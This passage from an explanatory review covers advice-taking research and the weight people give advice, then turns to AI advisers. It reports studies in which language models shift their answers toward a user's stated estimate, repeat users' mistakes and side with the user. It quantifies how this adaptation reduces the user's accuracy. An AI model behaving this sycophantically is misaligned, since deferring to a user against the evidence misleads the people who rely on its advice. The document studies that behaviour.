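# Advice-Taking When AI Advisers Adapt to the Person They Advise

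## How do experiments measure the weight people give to advice?

Advice-taking research, a branch of the psychology of judgment, studies how people respond to someone else's opinion when they already hold their own, as when a saver has picked a pension fund and then learns which one an adviser would pick. Most of this research uses numerical answers so that experimenters can compute exactly how far a person moved. The adviser was at first usually another participant and later often an algorithm. In nearly all of these experiments, the adviser's number did not depend on the answer the participant had just given.

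AI chatbots do not fit that picture well, because users often include their own estimate in the question and the system may then move its answer toward it. To work out how this shift affects the user's accuracy and confidence, it helps to start with the simpler case that psychologists have measured for thirty years, in which the advice does not shift toward the person's estimate.

### One trial

The standard experiment is the judge-advisor system, which goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. A participant called the judge estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. For example, the judge might look at a photograph of a jar and guess that it holds 100 coins, see advice of 60, and give a final estimate of 84.

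Write J for the judge's initial estimate, A for the advice and F for the final estimate. The weight of advice, w, is the share of the distance from J to A that the judge moves:

w = (F − J) / (A − J) = (84 − 100) / (60 − 100) = 0.4

The judge's first estimate differed from the adviser's by 40 coins, and the judge moved 16 coins toward the advice, so the weight on advice, w, is 16/40 = 0.4. Solving the same formula for the final estimate, F, gives a weighted average of the judge's first estimate, J, and the advice, A, which is F = (1 − w)J + wA. Here, F = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84.

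A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 that the judge moved halfway to it, and 1 that the judge adopted it outright. Weights can also fall outside this range. A judge who reacts to the advice by going up to 108 has a weight of −0.2, and one who overshoots to 50 has a weight of 1.25. Such cases are rare. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal that puts them at perhaps under 5 percent. Researchers usually trim these weights to 0 or 1, but an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, kept negative weights down to −1 so that a move away from the advice would count as one. The measure has several statistical faults. One is that the formula divides by zero when the advice equals the judge's own estimate, so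 researchers drop those trials.

An average weight can also mislead about what individual people do. Løhre and Halkjelsvik point out that weights tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, because on any one question many judges keep their own number, some take the adviser's, and some choose the midpoint. A mean of 0.4 mostly reflects a mixture of these responses.

### Why the middle is a good place to be

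Researchers usually judge whether a weight is too low by comparing it with averaging. Suppose two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. When both guess too high or both guess too low, the midpoint misses by the average of their two misses, which is as good as picking one of them at random. When one guesses too high and the other too low, which psychologists call bracketing, their errors partly cancel and the midpoint misses by less than that average. Over many questions, averaging therefore does at least as well as relying on either person, and it gains from every case of bracketing.

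If the jar holds 75 coins, the judge's first guess was off by 25 and the advice by 15. The midpoint, 80, would have been off by 5, and the judge's final estimate, 84, was off by 9. On a single question, the better of the two guessers may beat the midpoint, but the judge rarely knows in advance which one that will be.

Judges should give their own estimate and the advice equal weight only when both are equally reliable. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, accuracy is highest when the weight on the advice equals the variance of the judge's errors divided by the sum of the two error variances. An adviser whose error variance is half the judge's should therefore get a weight of two thirds, while one who produces random numbers should get none.

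The argument also depends heavily on the two estimates having independent errors. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian television show in which contestants estimated odd quantities, such as how far a cow walks in a day, and could ask family, celebrities or their home town for a second estimate. Contestant and adviser erred on opposite sides in only 30 of 147 cases. They tended to share the same wrong intuitions, so averaging would have gained the contestants almost nothing.

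### What people do

Bonaccio and Dalal's review put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3, but the best current estimate is 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. It comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. The true value may be somewhat lower, since the meta-analysis also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished.

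Judges moved further toward the advice when the experimenter's description made the adviser sound better. They moved 32 percent of the way when the description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. With a neutral adviser, judges also moved further on subjective or uncertain questions (55 percent) than on questions with a definite answer (35 percent). The judge's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

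Psychologists use the term egocentric discounting for the general pattern in which people give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. A low weight is therefore not proof of discounting. By the variance rule above, 0.32 is the right weight for an adviser whose error variance is a little over twice the judge's, while 0.48 is too low for a real expert. Jaquiery complains in the thesis chapter *Context of advice* that many experiments do not report enough to work out the right weight. Where researchers can work it out, they find that judges do give advice too little weight.

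### Why people discount advice

Jaquiery points out in a review of the experiments that people combine other people's estimates well as long as their own is not among them. Having their own estimate among them makes people worse at combining them, and psychologists have offered several explanations for this.

The oldest explanation for why people give advice too little weight is overconfidence. Judges think they are better at the task than the adviser, so they give their own estimate more weight. This explains why people take more advice on hard questions, for instance when a photograph is blurred and they feel less sure. But Soll and Mannes (2011) separated judges' ratings of ability from their use of advice, and found that judges gave advice too little weight even by their own ratings.

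A second account, from Yaniv and Kleinberger, is that the judge knows why she said 100 but not why the adviser said 60, so her own number seems better supported. Trouche and colleagues tested this in 2018 by secretly swapping the labels, so that participants saw their own estimate presented as the advice and the advice presented as their own. Participants favored whichever number they believed to be theirs. That result is hard to explain on this account, because changing a label does not change a person's reasons. An earlier label swap by Harvey and Harries had already ruled out anchoring, the idea that the first number a person thinks of keeps later ones close to it.

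Naïve realism is the tendency to see one's own view as reality and other people's views as distorted. It predicts that people will discount advice, but it less readily explains why advice changes their judgments at all.

Trouche and colleagues prefer to explain discounting as wariness. Outside the laboratory, advisers sometimes want things that the judge does not, so a habit of discounting advice protects the judge when it is bad or self-serving. Jaquiery adds that even a well-meaning adviser may have spent five minutes on a problem that the judge has worried about for weeks. The judge may also misread the advice, or mistake a confident manner for a confident opinion. People who expect these problems will discount advice by default, even in an experiment where none of them applies, so on this view discounting is not irrational.

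That seems a fair objection to the word "irrational", but whatever the origin of the habit, someone paired with an honest and equally good adviser still ends up further from the truth than the midpoint of the two estimates would be. The objection also gives a reason to doubt that laboratory weights carry over to other settings, and some evidence suggests they do not. On the Norwegian show, where contestants could win up to about $10,000 and chose when to ask for help, the average weight was 0.58. Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite a 2022 experiment in which general practitioners estimated the chance of cancer from written patient descriptions and then saw the output of a validated risk algorithm. The average weight they gave it was 0.54.

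### The weight people put on AI advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cast doubt on the long-held view that people distrust algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that an algorithm had computed the figure, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. The stranger weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to copy the advice.

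Newer work mostly agrees. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tried to overcome algorithm aversion but could not produce it in two preregistered studies. However, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that found a strong preference for human advice among people who had to decide whether to follow it. According to Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, nobody has yet made the direct comparison in clinicians.

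The measured weight of advice can depend on how it is calculated. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an experiment with 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment. They forecast figures for an imaginary city with advice from a municipal AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The experimenters wrote all the advice beforehand. Averaged person by person, the weights were 0.38 for the municipal system, 0.41 for the assistant and 0.44 for the expert. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds at once gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which moved the municipal system from lowest to highest. The pooled fit counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the participant's own estimate. With so few participants, and different tasks for each source, neither ranking is very reliable. Under both methods, though, all three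 sources had a substantial but partial influence.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the most informative recent study, tested 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio made by an AI system, and could then revise their own. They received a bonus that depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, without knowing which model had made it. The experiment took place in the spring of 2024, when these were leading models, but both are now long outdated.

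Because chance decided who saw which portfolio, Choi and colleagues could measure the causal effect of the advice. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in what people finally chose. They also computed a weight of advice for each person. With eleven numbers in place of one, they took the line from a participant's first portfolio to the recommended one and measured how far along that line the revision went:

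w = (F − J) · (A − J) / |A − J|²

Here J, A and F are lists of eleven shares, and the dot means the sum of the products of matching entries. When each list has only one number, the expression reduces to the ordinary formula. Of the 400 participants, 81 percent made some change, and their mean weight was 0.51. Counting the other participants as 0 lowers the mean to 0.41, very close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general. A short written rationale beside the recommendation made no detectable difference.

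There is no correct pension portfolio, so 0.41 does not by itself show that these people discounted the advice too much. One result does look like overconfidence. When asked afterward, 27 percent believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's. Only 3 percent were right. Those who believed it wrongly had moved about 14 percent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for the others. Since the question came after the decision, some may have adopted the belief to justify their choice.

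In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from photographs how likely it was that a person was over 21, with the help of an AI's estimate. They gave the AI's estimate about 0.03 less weight for each additional ten points of confidence in their own judgment, and about 0.03 more for each additional ten points of accuracy they credited to the AI.

People do not seem to adjust the weight from case to case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Sometimes participants had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm much the same weight either way, so they followed it too closely when they had that information and not closely enough when they did not. This raised prediction error by 20 to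 61 percent. A constant w is therefore a crude but plausible description of how a person weighs advice, which makes advice-taking easier to model.

### Confidence and calibration

Many of these experiments also ask how sure the judge is. Logg and colleagues had participants state, after each guess, the chance that it was within ten pounds of the truth. Researchers can use such answers to measure calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often she is right. Suppose a judge says "70 percent" for each of 20 photographs. She is well calibrated if about 14 of her guesses fall within ten pounds, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 10 do.

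Calibration differs from accuracy, since a judge who is right half the time and reports 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. Advice can also push confidence and accuracy in opposite directions, which the weight of advice would not reveal. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice made people more confident while their share of correct answers fell by about 18 percentage points.

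### An adviser who has not heard the question's answer

Nearly all the results so far rest on the assumption, seldom stated, that the adviser forms the advice without knowing the judge's estimate. Experimenters have good reason to design studies this way, since it lets them control what the judge sees. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, the advice on trustworthiness was the average rating of 199 people from an earlier study. In the practice rounds of the coin-jar experiment *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, it was a number within 5 percent of the true count. The Korean savers saw one of two portfolios that existed before they chose anything. Even on the television show, contestants and advisers had the same 30 seconds to commit to a number, which kept the advisers from basing their numbers on the contestant's.

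Liu and Sinchaisri write that the advice literature "typically treats advisors as passive and non-strategic". According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), experimenters studying algorithmic advice typically set the algorithm's behavior and deliver its output in a fixed form.

Dropping the assumption takes two more definitions. The private estimate, P, is what the adviser would say without knowing the judge's estimate. The adaptation rate, s, is the share of the distance from the private estimate to the judge's estimate that the advice moves:

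A = (1 − s)P + sJ

When s = 0, the adviser gives its private estimate, as in the classic experiments. When s = 1, it repeats the judge's number. An adaptive adviser falls between the two. In the coin jar example, if the adviser's private estimate is 60, the judge has said 100, and s is 0.5, the advice is 80. The judge cannot tell this from the honest opinion of someone whose private estimate is 80.

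The rate can also be negative. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an adviser who knows that the judge will move only part of the way toward the advice exaggerates it, away from the judge's own estimate. To bring a judge with a weight of 0.4 from 100 down to 60, the adviser would have to give an estimate of 0, which corresponds to s = −1.5.

Researchers can sometimes observe an AI system's private estimate by asking for it in a separate conversation. Maier and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. When they put a donation decision directly to a language model, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. When the model advised participants and named a sum, it suggested about £37 on average. This comparison does not show how much of the shift, if any, came from an amount the participant had mentioned first.

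## Do AI advisers move toward the estimate a user has stated?

A medical trial made it possible, almost by accident, to compare an AI's answers with and without a user's estimate in view.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customized with detailed instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers.

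Graders who did not know where an answer came from gave an average of 85 percent to the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first. Physicians who answered on their own first averaged 75 percent, then 82 percent after consulting the AI. The 3-point gap between 85 and 82 percent may be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than the other group. The AI alone scored highest, though not significantly higher than the physicians who used it. The paper gives the AI's score as both 90 percent, which is the median (89.5, rounded), and 87 percent, which appears to be the mean.

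The researchers wanted two independent opinions on each case, so they told the AI to do its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". But the person running the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the AI's lists often looked like the physicians'.

To check whether the AI moved toward physicians' answers, the team drew 58 cases at random, 29 from each group, all from two of the six patients. They looked for the three diagnoses that a physician had written before consulting the AI in the AI's list of five. All three appeared in 48 percent of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answers, and in 3 percent when it had not seen any physician's answers. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52 percent of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answers and 24 percent when it had seen none.

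The lists the AI wrote without a physician's answers serve as its private estimate, P. Since the patients and the physicians' answers were the same in both comparisons, the obvious explanation for the gap is that the AI's lists moved toward what the physicians had written. But the sample is small, and the team thought of the check only after reading transcripts. Overlap also cannot be converted into an adaptation rate, because a list of five has room for the physician's three diagnoses and two others, so the AI's original first choice may have stayed at the top.

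The advice was still useful to physicians who had entered their own diagnoses first. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and 97 percent of these physicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. In about half of the sampled cases, those recommendations included every diagnosis the physician had just entered.

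### Users' mistakes in the AI's advice

If an AI's advice moves toward the user's estimate, users who start with a worse estimate should get worse advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) looked for this pattern in free conversation in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the evidence warrants. The 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by their importance for survival in imagined emergencies. They made a first ranking alone, discussed the problem with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. GPT-4o did not have the expert ranking that the researchers treated as correct.

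The researchers scored each ranking and the AI's recommended top six by their agreement with the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the top places count most. Better first rankings predicted better advice, with a coefficient of 0.478 (95 percent confidence interval 0.125 to 0.831). A user whose first ranking scored 0.10 higher therefore tended to get advice that scored about 0.05 higher.

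The AI's advice also repeated users' specific mistakes. Users' first rankings contained on average 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen, and each additional wrong item was associated with about a quarter of an additional wrong item in the AI's list. Advice that repeated all of a user's wrong items scored about 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, partly because each repeated mistake took a place that a correct item could have had. Users' final rankings also scored about 0.09 lower when the advice repeated all of their wrong items than when it repeated none. However, after adjusting for repeated mistakes, advice that shared more items with the user's ranking was better overall.

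This evidence of adaptation is weaker than the evidence from the physicians, because the researchers did not measure what GPT-4o would have recommended to someone who had given no ranking. People and language models share some wrong intuitions, so an emergency that misleads users may also mislead GPT-4o. The regression of advice quality on first rankings, as the paper describes it, does not adjust for differences between emergencies, so some of the 0.478 could come from these shared errors.

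The experiment also tested whether training users helps. Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that warned of sycophancy. Then 28 participants learned general rules for writing clear prompts, while 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. The second kind of training did not reduce the share of users' mistakes that reappeared in the advice. It did reduce the odds that a wrong item appeared at the same rank as in the user's list, by about three quarters relative to the other group. The AI's order for the wrong items it shared with the user also became less like the user's order, but the second group had started out with more mirroring on this measure, so some of the fall may be a return to a more typical level. Final rankings did not detectably improve.

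### How far the answer moves

Numerical answers make it possible to estimate the adaptation rate itself. Rearranging A = (1 − s)P + sJ gives

s = (A − P) / (J − P)

which is the same calculation as the weight of advice, with the AI in the judge's place. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, report the averages it needs. They asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions mini and nano, to rate 25 morally ambiguous acts from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable). One was a financial analyst's use of unapproved software for a budget report. Each model rated each act 33 times without an opinion in the prompt, and 33 times with each of four user ratings.

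On its own, GPT-5.4 mini rated acts that involved defying authority 0.32 on average. When the user called the act unacceptable and rated it −5, the average fell to −3.45. The adaptation rate is (−3.45 − 0.32) / (−5 − 0.32), or about 0.71. The full GPT-5.4 moved less on the same acts, from 1.52 to 0.90, a rate of about 0.10. But on acts involving harm, it moved from −2.35 to −3.79, a rate of about 0.54.

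When the user gave a milder rating of −2, the models' average answers were within half a point of −2 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and moral topic, compared with 6 of the 15 without the user's rating.

Approval had much less influence. When the user rated an act +5, neither mini nor nano moved reliably toward that rating on any topic. Zhou and colleagues suggest that safety training may make cautious answers easier to produce than permissive ones. A rating of +5 was also less plausible for these acts, which may also have contributed. Because the rate depends on what the user says, a single value of s only roughly summarizes how a model responds. The −5 and +5 prompts also claimed that there was a clear consensus, so they measure the effect of that claim as well as the effect of one person's view. The individual rates are imprecise because there were only five acts per topic.

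Another way to measure the pull uses two numbers, one too high and one too low. It comes from research on anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked language models 50 factual questions with numerical answers. The prompt first mentioned a number 1.5 times the true value, or the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is

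[ln(answer after high number) − ln(answer after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the true value is 120, the two numbers are 180 and 80. A model that answers 130 after the high number and 110 after the low one has an index of about 0.21. An index of 0 means that the number made no difference, and 1 that the answers were as far apart as the numbers. If the model mixes its private estimate with the number it has seen, and does so on a logarithmic scale, the index is exactly the adaptation rate. The researcher can compute it without knowing the private estimate, because that cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other.

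Jhang attributed the same numbers to an unrelated random-number generator in some prompts and to a reliable reference source in others. The difference between the two indexes shows how far a model distinguishes a number worth considering from one that is not.

With random numbers, the index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, so its answers followed the numbers almost completely. The index was 0.04 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also depended on the wording of the request. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered the index to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

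GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are far newer than the models that the physicians and the survival players used, but their small indexes do not show that new models no longer adapt. GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly in the preliminary round, so its estimates on those questions would not be expected to move. A random number is also a poor substitute for the opinion of a user who has thought about the question.

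### When the user's opinion is evidence

Advice might move toward a user's estimate for at least three reasons. The AI may treat the estimate as evidence, it may reuse material already in the conversation, or its training may have rewarded agreement with users. Any mixture of these could explain the results with the physicians and the survival players. The distinction matters because an adviser should move if it learns something from the user's estimate. A physician's list of diagnoses, for example, contains information that the adviser should use.

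How far the advice should shift depends on how reliable the user's statement is. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of financial advice from language models, sets a benchmark by treating a stated risk tolerance as the true attitude plus noise.

Models respond more to informed opinions than to arbitrary cues. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two everyday options was better for someone. A recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances shifted the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in every model. A label that the prompt described as randomly assigned often had only a small effect.

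In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of an opinion from the effect of the user holding it. They asked models for the probability that a conversation would end in a certain way, that an act was moral, or that an act was acceptable in a given country. Each question had one version with no opinion, one saying that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and one in which the user said "I believe" it would.

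Suppose a model gives a claim a 60 percent probability when the prompt mentions no one's opinion, 65 percent when it says Emma believes the claim, and 75 percent when it says the user does. Atwell and colleagues measure these changes in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which give more weight to a shift of the same number of percentage points when it is near 0 or 100 percent. The total shift is 0.69. Of that, 0.21 would occur whoever held the opinion, and the remaining 0.48 is specific to the user.

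The total shift for GPT-4o-mini was 0.398, enough to move a 50 percent estimate to about 60 percent. Most of that shift, 0.323, appeared when the opinion belonged to a third person, and only 0.075 was specific to the user. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the total was 0.152, with 0.069 specific to the user. By contrast, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, had a total shift of 1.161, which would move 50 percent to 76 percent, and practically all of it depended on the opinion being the user's. Mistral 7B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the larger Llama 3.2 3B also shifted further for the user than for a third person.

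If the experiment had compared only the versions with no opinion and with the user's opinion, GPT-4o-mini's whole shift would have looked like sycophancy. Including Emma's opinion does not isolate sycophancy perfectly because, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, a user who mentions only Emma's opinion may be hinting at their own. There can also be good reasons to give a user's view more weight than a stranger's, for instance when the question is about the user's own life.

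BASIL also compares the model's answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The researchers ask the model for its probability of an outcome X before some piece of evidence E, and for the probability of E if X is true and if it is false. From these they compute what the model should say after learning E:

Pr*(X | E) = Pr(E | X) Pr(X) / [Pr(E | X) Pr(X) + Pr(E | not X) (1 − Pr(X))]

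Suppose a model starts with a 50 percent estimate that X is true, and estimates that the evidence had a 60 percent chance of appearing if X is true and a 20 percent chance if X is false. After seeing the evidence, its estimate should be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 percent. If its estimate is instead 80 percent, and rises to 90 percent once the user agrees, the user's opinion has tripled the error from 5 points to 15. But if its estimate is 65 percent and the user's opinion raises it to 75, the opinion has eliminated the error.

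For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion raised the typical error by about 10 points on questions where the model had already moved too far, and lowered it by about as much where the model had not moved far enough. Overall, the error hardly changed. The rise follows almost by definition, since an answer that is already too high gets worse if it goes higher. More importantly, the benchmark takes account of E but not of the user's opinion, so it can show whether the opinion disturbs the model's handling of other evidence, but not how much the opinion itself should have counted.

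Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, came closer to that question by making a language model the judge. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. Because the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, the researchers could calculate how much the advice should change Gemma's confidence.

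Gemma's confidence moved 1.10 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes when the advice agreed with its first choice, and 2.58 times as far when the advice disagreed. People in the same position usually move too little. For example, if Gemma is 75 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 56 percent, and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 27 percent, and it would switch.

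The researchers found the same overreaction to disagreement in GPT-4o. They could not test OpenAI's o1-preview for it, because the method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer, which OpenAI did not make available.

After opposing advice, Gemma switched its answer in 39 percent of cases when the prompt displayed its first answer and in 85 percent when that answer was hidden. An AI that reads a user's estimate before giving any answer is more like Gemma in the hidden case, because its prompt contains no earlier answer of its own.

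The adviser in this experiment was another model, so training to agree with users is not the most natural explanation. A model can apparently treat an opinion as evidence and still give it far too much weight.

### Copying from the conversation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text so far, so words already in the conversation can become more likely to appear again, whoever wrote them. Koyuturk and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-4o recommended a user's wrong items in their study simply because those items kept coming up in the discussion.

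Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, offer the best evidence that some of the pull toward a user's estimate can occur without training in how to treat users. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models further trained as assistants. The models read a sentence about a slot machine that contained an irrelevant low or high number, then answered a numerical question by choosing among nine options. There were 100 questions in all.

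The base version of Qwen2.5-7B moved 11 percent of the range of options toward the low number and 13 percent toward the high one. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B moved about 4 percent in each direction. These models had not yet had the training that could have rewarded agreement with users. The assistant version of Qwen moved further, by 14 percent toward the low number and 20 percent toward the high one. The assistant version of Llama moved further than its base version toward low numbers but less far toward high ones. Further training therefore changes how far the models move, but it is not the only cause of the movement.

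The order of opinions in a prompt also affects the model's answer. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, told models about a bet between the user and a friend over a factual question and asked who had won. They used 100 questions and varied which of the two was right and whose claim came last. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large all tended to favor the claim that came last. When the user was wrong, Gemini named her the winner in 12.5 percent of cases if her claim came first and in 23.9 percent if it came last. The user and her claim were the same in both orders, so the difference can't be explained by evidence or by deference to her.

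There are limits to how far models copy an answer they are shown. Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then displayed the wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model abandoned that answer in about 75 percent of cases, but abandoned a correct answer in only 9 percent. So it was still processing the question, at least when it could easily answer it. According to Owusu and colleagues, earlier work by two of them found that models resist irrelevant numbers when they are confident, even if they are wrong, and are influenced by them when they are unsure. If the same is true of users' estimates, an AI adviser will move most toward a user's estimate when it is least sure of its own answer.

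### Training that rewards agreement

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a model can learn to agree. Everett et al. and Zhou et al. both give this explanation and rely on Sharma et al. (2023), who found that human raters, and the automated raters built to imitate them, sometimes preferred agreement to an accurate correction.

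The bets test more directly whether a model favors its user, because someone else loses when it does. The user was right half the time, so an impartial judge should side with her in about 50 percent of cases. Averaged over the four versions of the prompt, GPT-4o sided with her in 53 percent of cases, Gemini in 56 percent, Claude in 43 percent and Mistral in 45 percent. Claude and Mistral no longer leaned against the user when there was no bet and the question was only whether the user, or her friend, was right.

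Ben Natan and Tsur speculate that training for fairness made Claude and Mistral overcorrect when a third person stood to lose. They did not test this, but their results do not fit the simple account that training on human preferences makes every model side with the user. Gemini tended to favor both the user and the last claim, and the two effects added up, so it sided with a wrong user most often when she spoke last.

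Training can also reduce the extra weight a model gives the user's opinion. Atwell and colleagues chose Llama 3.2 1B, the model that had shifted most in response to the user's opinion, and selected 600 questions on which its answers without a stated opinion came closest to Bayes' rule. They trained it to give those same answers when the user or a third person had stated an opinion. Afterward, the part of the shift specific to the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120. The total shift fell much less, from 1.161 to 0.776, because the model now also shifted a lot in response to a third person's opinion.

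## What happens to accuracy when advice already contains the judge's own estimate?

In the coin-jar example, the jar holds 75 coins. The judge guesses 100, the adviser's private estimate is 60, and the judge moves 40 percent of the way toward the advice she gets. If the adviser gives its private estimate, she ends at 84. If it first moves halfway toward her guess and says 80, she ends at 92. She is equally willing to take advice in both cases, but the adviser's private estimate moves her only half as far in the second, and her error is 17 coins instead of 9.

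The general result takes two steps. Start with the definition of the adaptation rate, A = (1 − s)P + sJ, and subtract J from both sides:

A − J = (1 − s)(P − J)

The judge's final estimate is F = J + w(A − J). Substituting the first line into it gives

F = J + w(1 − s)(P − J)

The effective weight of the adviser's private estimate in the final estimate is w(1 − s), which here is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A researcher who recorded only J, A and F would compute a weight of advice of (92 − 100) / (80 − 100) = 0.4, because that formula measures how far the judge moved toward the advice she saw. To find the effective weight, the researcher also needs P.

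### The cost in accuracy

Suppose that judge and adviser are both unbiased, that their errors are independent, and that each has errors with a standard deviation of 10 coins. "Typical error" below means the square root of the average squared error, which for an unbiased estimate equals the standard deviation. If k is the effective weight, then

var(F) = (1 − k)² var(J) + k² var(P)

Without advice, the judge's typical error is 10.0. If she puts a weight of 0.39 on independent advice, the average found in experiments, the variance is 0.61² × 100 + 0.39² × 100 = 52.4, and her typical error falls to 7.2. A weight of 0.5 would give the lowest typical error, 7.1, so discounting the advice makes her only slightly less accurate. If the adviser moves halfway toward her estimate, the effective weight on the adviser's independent estimate drops to 0.195, and her typical error is 8.3.

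A better adviser, whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 coins, could reduce the judge's error to 4.5 coins. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.39, her error is 6.4 coins when the adviser does not adapt and 8.1 coins when it moves halfway toward her own estimate. With that much adaptation, halving the adviser's error improves her final estimate by only about 0.2 coins.

| Adviser's private error | Adaptation rate s | Error of the advice | Effective weight | Judge's final error |
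|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.39 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.195 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.39 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.312 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.195 | 8.1 |

In the first two rows, the advice becomes more accurate but the judge's final estimate becomes less accurate. A developer who scored only the advice would count the adaptation as an improvement. Incorporating the judge's estimate made the advice more accurate, but it also made the advice's errors more like hers. If the errors are normally distributed, the adviser's private estimate falls on the opposite side of the truth from the judge's estimate half the time. The adapted advice does so only a quarter of the time, so its errors cancel hers less often.

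These figures are illustrative and assume that the judge still gives advice a weight of 0.39 when it starts nearer to her own estimate. The experiments behind that average mostly used advice that did not adapt. To offset an adaptation rate of 0.5, she would have to double her weight to 0.78. Results from the experiments reviewed in *Context of advice* differ even on the direction of any change. Some found that people give nearer advice more weight, Hütter and Ache found that they give it less, and others found that they give the most weight to advice at a moderate distance.

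### When the adviser should move

An adviser that has seen the judge's estimate has two estimates to combine, just as the judge does. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derived the variance rule for weighing advice from independent, unbiased, normally distributed errors. The same rule gives the right adaptation rate for an adviser that wants to give the most accurate advice it can:

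s* = var(P) / (var(P) + var(J))

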